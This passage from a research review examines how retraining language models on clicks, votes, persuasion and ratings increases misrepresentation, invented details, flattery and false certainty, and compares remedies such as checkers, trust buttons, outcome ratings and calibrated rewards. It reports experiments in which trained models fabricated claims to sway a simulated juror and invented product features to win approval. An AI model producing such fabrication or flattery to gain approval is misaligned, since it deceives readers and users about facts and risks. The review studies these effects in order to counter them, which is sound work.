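"Disinformation" is a narrow measure here. GPT-4o checked only for numbers and quantitative claims that were missing from the source, so it would miss an invented motive but count a correct figure from another source as disinformation. The populism test checked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which are not necessarily false.

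### How much of the change comes from the audience

The paper's abstract makes the link between popularity and dishonesty look stronger than the table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with the rise in Qwen's disinformation.

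Several of the changes are also small in absolute terms. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13 or 15. The researchers ran the judge three times and averaged the results. The repeated runs show how much the judge varies, but not how much the outcome would change if they retrained the model.

A second version of the experiment gives some idea of the noise in these results. El and Zou replaced the personas with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models had not adapted to either audience, so their disinformation rates should have been the same both times. Yet the untrained Llama's rate was 7.78% in one version and 5.86% in the other, a gap almost as large as the fall after training. Qwen's increase is more convincing, because its rate after training with text feedback was 4.79% with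 both audiences, well above either starting rate.

Bad behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version with the first audience, and in 13 of 20 with the second. With the second audience, misrepresentation and populist language rose in every comparison, disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence that audience choices increase misrepresentation and populist language is therefore firmer than the evidence about invented numbers.

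It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the audience's choices. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of comparisons, so training had hardly made them more popular, but they misrepresented products more often. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that fine-tuning might have had this effect whichever texts the researchers used. Models trained on posts from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, became less truthful, but so did models trained on a similar amount of Reddit text, and to a similar extent. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones, not with a copy trained on randomly picked texts, which would have shown the effect of the audience's choices.

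Models can also mislead customers without such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that in a simulated market of competing AI sellers, which was not designed to provoke misalignment, 12.6% of 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims.

### The examples and the rival views

In one example from El and Zou, a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, killed at least 78 people, according to the source article. The untrained model's post mentioned no death toll. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave "at least 78". After text feedback, it gave the toll as 80, and dropping "at least" added false certainty. The view about threat and bad news predicts an inflated death toll, but the model may simply have rounded the number, a habit that has nothing to do with readers.

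The sales example fits the view about false certainty better, since nothing in the pitch is alarming. The product was a case for a Garmin watch, and neither its description nor the untrained model's pitch named the material. Rejection fine-tuning produced a claim about "high-quality materials", and text feedback produced "soft and flexible silicone". The model presented an unknown as a pleasing fact, much as Llama-3-8B did in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues.

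In the election example, the untrained model called the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". Both trained versions added an enemy, "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Of the three examples, this one shows threat most clearly, and it resembles the moral outrage that gets many shares. But it may not distort the source, because both versions described the attack in the same words, which suggests that the words came from the candidate's own biography. If so, the model had learned which part of the biography to emphasise, and the speech reported the candidate's views accurately.

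In all three examples, the trained models added details, namely a number, a material and an opponent. If the model's habits prevailed, the text should have become vaguer, because models drop details when they rewrite. Selection seems able to reverse this loss, but some of the new details were false.

El and Zou note that a simulated reader may prefer text in its own style, in which case the trained models were partly learning to write like GPT-4o-mini, the model that simulated the audience. The personas were also unusual readers, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

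This experiment was unlikely to support the sceptical view, because the simulated readers saw the two texts but not the source, so they could not tell when an article's death toll differed from the source's. Most people who read a post are in the same position, but some know the subject or look it up, and El and Zou acknowledge that real readers might punish invented claims.

To test whether people share the simulated readers' taste, El and Zou showed 38 volunteers pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. The volunteers preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very close to the 55.9% preference rate among simulated buyers. El and Zou's statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they concerned only 49 pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. The volunteers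 also spent no money, and El and Zou did not check whether the descriptions people preferred were the inaccurate ones.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured both persuasion and accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model with web access checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

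The team used changes of opinion, not clicks or votes, as the audience signal for training. It fine-tuned small and large Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. It also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations and used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

Picking replies with the reward model made the Llama models more persuasive by 2.32 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had no reliable effect on persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points.

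The second result conflicts with that of El and Zou, who also fine-tuned on winning texts. This may be because some of the persuasive conversations came from stronger models, such as GPT-4o, so the Llama models were imitating models with more knowledge. A model repeatedly retrained on its own texts would not get this benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their result shows that training on persuasive texts does not always reduce accuracy.

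The number of factual claims is the strongest clue to how persuasion can rise while accuracy falls. The team gave the models eight different instructions. The most effective, to supply facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

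Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims also explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions the team compared. These are only correlations, and the estimate for the eight instructions is imprecise, but the pattern recurred when the reward model picked the replies, which made the Llama models more persuasive and added about one claim per conversation.

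The errors seem to be more a by-product of people's preference for detail than a result of people rewarding falsehood itself. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion after the team accounted for the total number of claims.

The heater report shows how this could happen. It may contain six or seven useful facts. A model that earns more approval for giving twenty has to recall or guess the rest, and those are more likely to be wrong. In the set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9. Making more claims explains only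 part of the increase, because 22.1 claims at the average error rate would include about 3.5 inaccurate ones.

The same mechanism could explain the Quetta post and the watch case. A post can only get a death toll wrong if it gives one. If readers tend to choose texts with specific details, repeated selection could increase the number of invented figures and materials, even though nobody prefers an invented detail to a true one. None of the four answers quite predicts this distortion. It is closest to false certainty, but it can make a text more alarming or more reassuring, depending on the subject.

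The reward model reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy differed much more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI trained the two versions differently but did not disclose how, so it is unclear whether user ratings contributed.

### A hundred steps against a simulated juror

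El and Zou selected texts once and trained once. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model repeat the cycle of writing, receiving a reaction and adjusting 100 times. They took the evidence from 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who stated its probability of voting to convict after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability. Because the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, the researchers could identify fabricated claims more reliably than in an open debate.

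Against a stubborn juror, who started with a 10% probability of convicting, the prosecutor fabricated about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 steps. It also became more persuasive. The version with four billion parameters raised the juror's probability by 49 percentage points at first and by 86 at the end. The prosecutor fabricated less against a neutral juror, who started at 50%. The fabrication also carried over to two tasks outside the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving advice on nutrition.

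Wei, Desai and colleagues then looked for the strategies associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief. These included false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change their mind, but also logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies, so the model could learn whichever was easiest.

This differs from the finding that fabrication did not make people easier to persuade. The simulated juror may have been more credulous than people, or the trial may have given the prosecutor too little real evidence. The same Qwen model played the juror and identified the fabrications, so any blind spot it had would affect both the reward and the measurement.

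Training also seems to have weakened the model's ability to recognise falsehoods. When the researchers asked different versions of the prosecutor whether the same fabricated claims were true, later versions accepted more of them. If a model corrects fewer of the selected falsehoods as training continues, a falsehood that its corrections initially kept rare could start to spread.

### Training on real clicks

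Companies have trained models on the choices of real readers, mostly to sell things. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta used past advertisements with the same picture but different text to train a reward model to predict which text drew more clicks. They then trained a Llama model, AdLlama, to score well on it. In a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers, those who received AdLlama's suggestions had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for those who received suggestions from a model that had only imitated good advertisements, a relative increase of 6.7%.

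Advertisers chose which suggestions to run, so someone who knew the product could reject a false claim before readers saw it. That safeguard is weaker when the false claim is flattering. Jiang and colleagues described their method as a single round of training on historical data and suggested repeating it with results from the model's own advertisements. They reported clicks and the number of advertisements created, but not whether the text was accurate.

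Alibaba completed one round of training a model on real shoppers' clicks on AI-written text. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) generated a million product titles and showed them to shoppers for two weeks alongside titles written by people. They collected 500,000 pairs in which the AI title had a higher click rate, and trained a Qwen model to write titles more like the AI titles in those pairs. The first AI titles had a click rate 0.46% below that of the human titles. After training, the new titles had a click rate 1.11% above that of the human titles across the platform.

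The model's instructions prohibited invented details such as prices, promotions or endorsements, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether it followed them. In one of their examples, a person had described a skincare set as offering "Deep Moisture & Soothing Care for Dry Skin", while the trained model's version advertised a "Remarkable Overnight Moisture Lock" for dry and sensitive skin. The seller's product information may have supported the new claims. If it did not, the error is appealing and specific, as with the silicone watch case.

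No one appears to have published an experiment that runs several rounds of training with real readers and checks the accuracy of each generation's texts. Williams and colleagues ran repeated rounds, but with simulated users. Meta trained many generations of models for AI characters, mostly on annotators' judgments, but the published results do not show how accuracy changed. A shopping platform could fill much of this gap using its existing records. It could compare each generation of product titles with the sellers' product information and train a second model on titles chosen at random.

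## What would counteract each distortion

Suppose one patient in 1,000 fainted in trials of a migraine drug. A news site has a model write about the drug and retrains it on the articles that get the most clicks. The model leaves out the rate, so readers learn only that the drug can cause fainting, and a later version calls fainting a common side effect. Meanwhile, a company retrains its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from people who take the drug. These users like reassurance, and after a few rounds the chatbot tells them that side effects are mild and never mentions fainting.

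Making the text calmer, for example by penalising alarming words, would help on the news site but make the chatbot's distortion worse. The site's readers think the risk is much higher than one in 1,000, so it would help to change "fainting is a common side effect" to something like "some patients have fainted". The chatbot's users already think the risk is close to zero, and the same penalty would remove any warnings that were left, such as advice to sit down when dizzy. A remedy that works for both needs some information about the evidence. Developers can get this information by checking texts, by asking the audience a different question, or by changing what the model has to write.

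### Checking texts before retraining

A person or program can reject bad texts before they reach the next model. No checker is perfect, and Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good one has to be. In their mathematical model, an AI sorts examples into two classes and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The checker keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones, and a new model trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the new model is perfectly accurate if

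p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and always wrong if p is above this limit. At the limit, the checker keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. Without a checker, the limit is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones raises it to 60%.

The new model can be perfect because a classifier learns the majority label. A language model that reproduces its training texts in proportion would keep producing false texts as often as they appear in its training data. The calculation also leaves out the audience. In the heater example, readers' choices multiplied the share of a rare falsehood by about 1.2 each round, and a checker would change this to about 1.2 × ψ/φ. The falsehood dies out only if accurate texts are more than 1.2 times as likely to pass the check as false ones.

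With a checker that passes 90% of accurate texts and 80% of false ones, the false share would rise from 5% to 9% in ten rounds, instead of to 25% without the checker, but it would still eventually approach 100%. If the checker passed only 60% of false texts, their share would fall below 1% in ten rounds. When readers choose among very many candidates, the false share falls only if accurate texts are more than 1.5 times as likely to pass as false ones.

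Feng and colleagues also tested checkers on news summaries. They trained Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and trained new models on selected summaries. Choosing the eighth of Llama-2's summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones produced a better model than training on all the professional summaries. Selection by Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Selection by Llama-2 itself worked better. Developers can't assume that a stronger model is a better checker, and should measure how often a checker passes good texts and how often it passes bad ones.

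The scores in this test measured shared words, not truth, so "the drug does cause fainting" and "the drug does not cause fainting" would score almost the same.

Over many rounds, the checker's mistakes matter more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple linear model that repeated checking and retraining leads the model to what the checker treats as correct. A stricter checker speeds this up but does not change the result. A slightly biased checker can improve the model at first by removing random errors, but the gains then stop or reverse. If a checker treats fainting as too rare to mention, the model will eventually leave it out.

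Yi and colleagues ran 15 rounds of news summarising with a small language model. Scores rose and then levelled off with a checker, but stayed near their starting point without one. The checker again compared summaries with human-written ones, which a developer would not have for most new articles. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) adds that a checker with narrow criteria can remove the variety that repeated training needs, so rare content is at particular risk.

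### What fact-checking misses

Like the heater summary without its rate, texts from both drug loops could pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check for several rounds. A fact-checker would catch the claim that fainting is common, but not the earlier omission of the rate that led to it, or the chatbot's failure to mention fainting. Slanted emphasis is even harder to catch, since an article can put the fainting in its headline and the rate in its last paragraph.

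To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source and see whether the text includes each important fact. For the drug, these might be the side effect, its rate and how many patients took part in the trials. Someone has to decide which facts are important, because a summary can't keep them all. Giving the writer the source again may not be enough, since doing so did not remove the slant in the nuclear energy chains.

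### Trust and distrust buttons

A developer could instead change what the audience signal measures. People can like a post they think is false, so Globig, Holtz and colleagues added trust and distrust buttons to simulated social media platforms and tested them in six experiments with 951 people (*Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread*, 2023).

In the first experiment, 106 Americans reacted to 100 posts from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, half of them true. They trusted true posts more often than false ones by 9.9 percentage points, and distrusted false posts more often than true ones by 15.6 points. For likes and dislikes, the gaps were 6.0 and 3.4 points.

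Most of the improvement came from the distrust button. Judging from the reported averages, people distrusted about 42% of false posts and 26% of true ones, while they disliked about 25% of false posts and 22% of true ones. Trust votes and likes differed less. People trusted about 33% of true posts and 23% of false ones, and liked about 22% of true posts and 16% of false ones. In relative terms, those two gaps are almost the same, so a developer who replaced likes with trust votes alone would gain little.

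The buttons also affected what people shared. In another experiment, participants decided which posts to share and then saw how many others had reacted. Those who saw trust or distrust counts shared true posts 18 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with 8.5 points for those who saw likes or dislikes. The first group did not share less overall. Both gaps were smaller, at 10.1 and 4.2 points, in an experiment that showed positive and negative counts together and used posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted about equally.

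Globig and colleagues did not train a model on these votes. If a developer did, the model could learn to seem trustworthy, much as a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes learned to make wrong answers convincing. Readers also found Gemini's rewritten sweetener texts more credible than the originals, so trust votes could reinforce a model's default level of certainty. Trust votes may also fail to correct the distortions in the drug loops, because news readers can't see that a rate is missing and patients may well trust a chatbot that reassures them.

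### Ratings after the outcome

Users can judge advice better once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train shopping assistants. A language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either straight away or after learning whether the chosen product had the feature the customer needed. These outcomes were simulated, so the training required no real purchases.

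The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the two kinds of assistant. Participants decided whether to buy a product and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. The value of a choice was −1 if the product was unsuitable, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
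|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so a thumbs-up button would not have revealed which one was misleading them. This is good evidence that later ratings can reduce false reassurance, although the study covered only ten shopping scenarios and used prewritten answers.

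People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so an assistant that scared them away from a suitable product would not lose points for it. The same would happen on the news site, where a reader who refuses the migraine drug never finds out that it would have been safe. For the chatbot, most later ratings would come from the 999 patients in 1,000 who did not faint and would still be happy with the reassurance.

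Simulated outcomes could include the rare case, but only if the simulator has information about it. Liang and colleagues point out that even with an inaccurate simulator, the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making the user more optimistic.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

If a model gains approval by telling one group what it wants to hear, a developer could require approval from other groups too. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, works this way. Users write notes to correct misleading posts, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful.

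*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula the system uses to predict how rater u will judge note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous the rater tends to be. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is high when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint, and the note appears publicly if i_n is at least 0.40.

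Suppose that 80% of raters lean left and give a partisan note 0.9 out of 1, while the other 20% lean right and give it 0.1. Its plain average is 0.74, which beats a note that everyone rates at 0.7. The formula attributes the gap between the groups to viewpoint and scores the partisan note at roughly the midpoint, 0.5, so the other note ranks higher.

This signal could also train a model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes a reward model that predicts how different types of rater would judge a note and uses the i_n calculated from those predictions as the reward. The proposal is part of a research agenda, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

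There is evidence, however, that AI text can win this kind of approval. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a language model write 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a 0-to-1 scale, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced.

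The AI notes appeared publicly less often than the human notes (13% compared with 18%), at least partly because AI writers had to wait until users flagged a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better. Li and Bakker measured how helpful raters found the notes and did not separately check whether the notes were true.

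Requiring broad approval should reduce partisan outrage and flattery of one side, but it also excludes true statements that one side dislikes. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. A model trained on broad approval might learn to avoid disputed facts, which would make it even blander.

The system also depends on which disagreements it measures. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that a single scale of viewpoints is too simple, because raters disagree along at least two. A minority of raters also casts most of the ratings. For the migraine drug, the political scale might be irrelevant, because left-leaning and right-leaning patients could all prefer reassurance. The chatbot would then win broad approval for the same omission.

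### Headlines that attract without exaggerating

Developers can also control the writing directly. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (March 2026), Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues argue that clickbait exaggerates legitimate techniques. For example, a headline can create curiosity by leaving out some detail, but it becomes clickbait when it withholds the essential fact.

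Their system steers a language model as it writes. Before the model picks each word, two smaller models score the candidates, one for engaging features and one for clickbait. The system adjusts the model's own preference as follows:

adjusted score = log probability + λ₁ × engagement − λ₂ × clickbait.

A higher λ₁ makes headlines more engaging, and a higher λ₂ makes them more restrained. With λ₂ = 1, as in the researchers' examples, the penalty is mild. It roughly halves the odds of choosing a word that gives the headline a clickbait score of 0.9 over one that gives it 0.2.

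The evidence consists of five example headlines, without data from readers, and the examples are not reassuring. A neutral headline reported that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract, according to a statement. The version with clickbait control was "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" It hinted at a controversy and dropped the source and the amount, although the version without clickbait control had kept the amount.

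This can happen because the formula does not compare the headline with the article. The control might prevent "Patients are collapsing!" on the news site, but it would not restore the rate of one in 1,000. A chatbot that never mentions fainting would also pass, with a very low clickbait score.

### Keeping rates, sources and hedges with their claims

A stricter rule would treat a claim, its probability, its source and its hedge as one unit, which the model could leave out only as a whole. "The drug can cause fainting" would break the rule, and "about one patient in 1,000 fainted in trials" would satisfy it. This would fix the news article. The chatbot could still leave out the whole unit, so it would also need a rule requiring it to mention serious side effects.

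The evidence for such rules is indirect. The word "rare" survived in Blaine and Boyer's chains because it belonged to the same sentence as the danger, and a request for accuracy slowed the loss of meaning in chains of GPT-3.5. Neither experiment involved retraining, in which the reward can work against the rule. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports earlier findings that reward models gave negative scores to hedged statements. A model that follows an instruction to keep hedges could therefore stop doing so after retraining.

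Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same problem in five reward models, including a leading one. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to wrong answers, all five models scored the hedged versions lower than plain wrong answers. When the correct answer was hedged, the models were on average 22.6% less accurate at scoring it above a wrong one.

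### Rewarding justified confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models preferred replies with high stated confidence, regardless of the reply's quality. They retrained the reward models to prefer high confidence on the better reply and low confidence on the worse one, using pairs of replies that people had already compared and adding high and low confidence scores at random.

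Training Llama3-8B with such a reward model reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on maths problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard training, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The method needs no list of correct answers, so it is practical for ordinary chat. But it assumes that the reply people preferred deserves more confidence. If users preferred the false reassurance about the migraine drug, the method would teach the chatbot to give it more confidently.

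If the correct answers are known, a developer can reward calibration directly. The Brier score penalises a model by (c − x)², where c is its stated confidence and x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence and 0.30 if it claims to be certain.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty equal to the difference between c and x, without squaring it. That penalty would encourage the false certainty it is meant to correct, because the same model would lose 0.42 on average by honestly stating 70% and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

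Tests support the squared version. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that small models became most overconfident when training rewarded only correct answers, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. But a model that nearly always states high confidence gives training little chance to reward doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first teaching the model a wider range of confidence levels, based on its own repeated attempts at each question. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

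Fein and colleagues changed existing reward models without retraining them. They compared a model's internal activity on hedged and plain answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and subtracted it. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness in one model from 0.18 to 0.39, but subtracting one and a half times as much reduced it to almost zero.

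The method failed on flattery. On questions they could otherwise answer, the five reward models preferred the user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to prefer agreement when the user was right. Whether agreement is flattery depends on whether the user is right, so a developer can't remove it the way they would remove a verbal habit.

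Calibration also has little effect on omissions. A model can be 99% sure that the migraine drug causes fainting, and be right, but still not say how rare the fainting is. If a chatbot never mentions fainting, there is no claim about it for a reward to score.

### Remedies compared

| Distortion | Remedy | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger exaggerated by a missing rate | Keep the rate with the claim and compare the text with its source | Indirect, from retelling and rewriting experiments | Someone must choose the important facts; emphasis can still mislead |
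| Rare danger left out | Require serious risks in the text and check the source for omissions | Mostly reasoning; no direct test | Needs a reliable source; the checker may also overlook rare facts |
| Invented details | Check texts before retraining | Moderate: Feng and colleagues and Yi and colleagues improved news summaries, but measured similarity to human text | The model inherits the checker's mistakes; a weak checker only slows the spread |
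| Popular false stories | Trust and distrust buttons | Good on simulated platforms, from Globig and colleagues; untested for training models | Rewards text that seems trustworthy; misses omissions |
| Flattery and false reassurance | Ratings after the outcome | Moderate, from a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios | Misses rare harms and people whom a false warning scared away |
| Partisan outrage | Approval from people who usually disagree | Moderate: Li and Bakker found broad approval for AI notes, but did not test accuracy | Rejects some disputed truths; misses errors that both sides share |
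| Clickbait | Controlled headline rewriting | Weak: five examples from Aperstein and colleagues | Can drop facts and sources; does not compare the headline with the article |
| False certainty | Calibrated rewards | Good on questions with known answers | Hard to apply to open-ended writing; does not restore missing facts |
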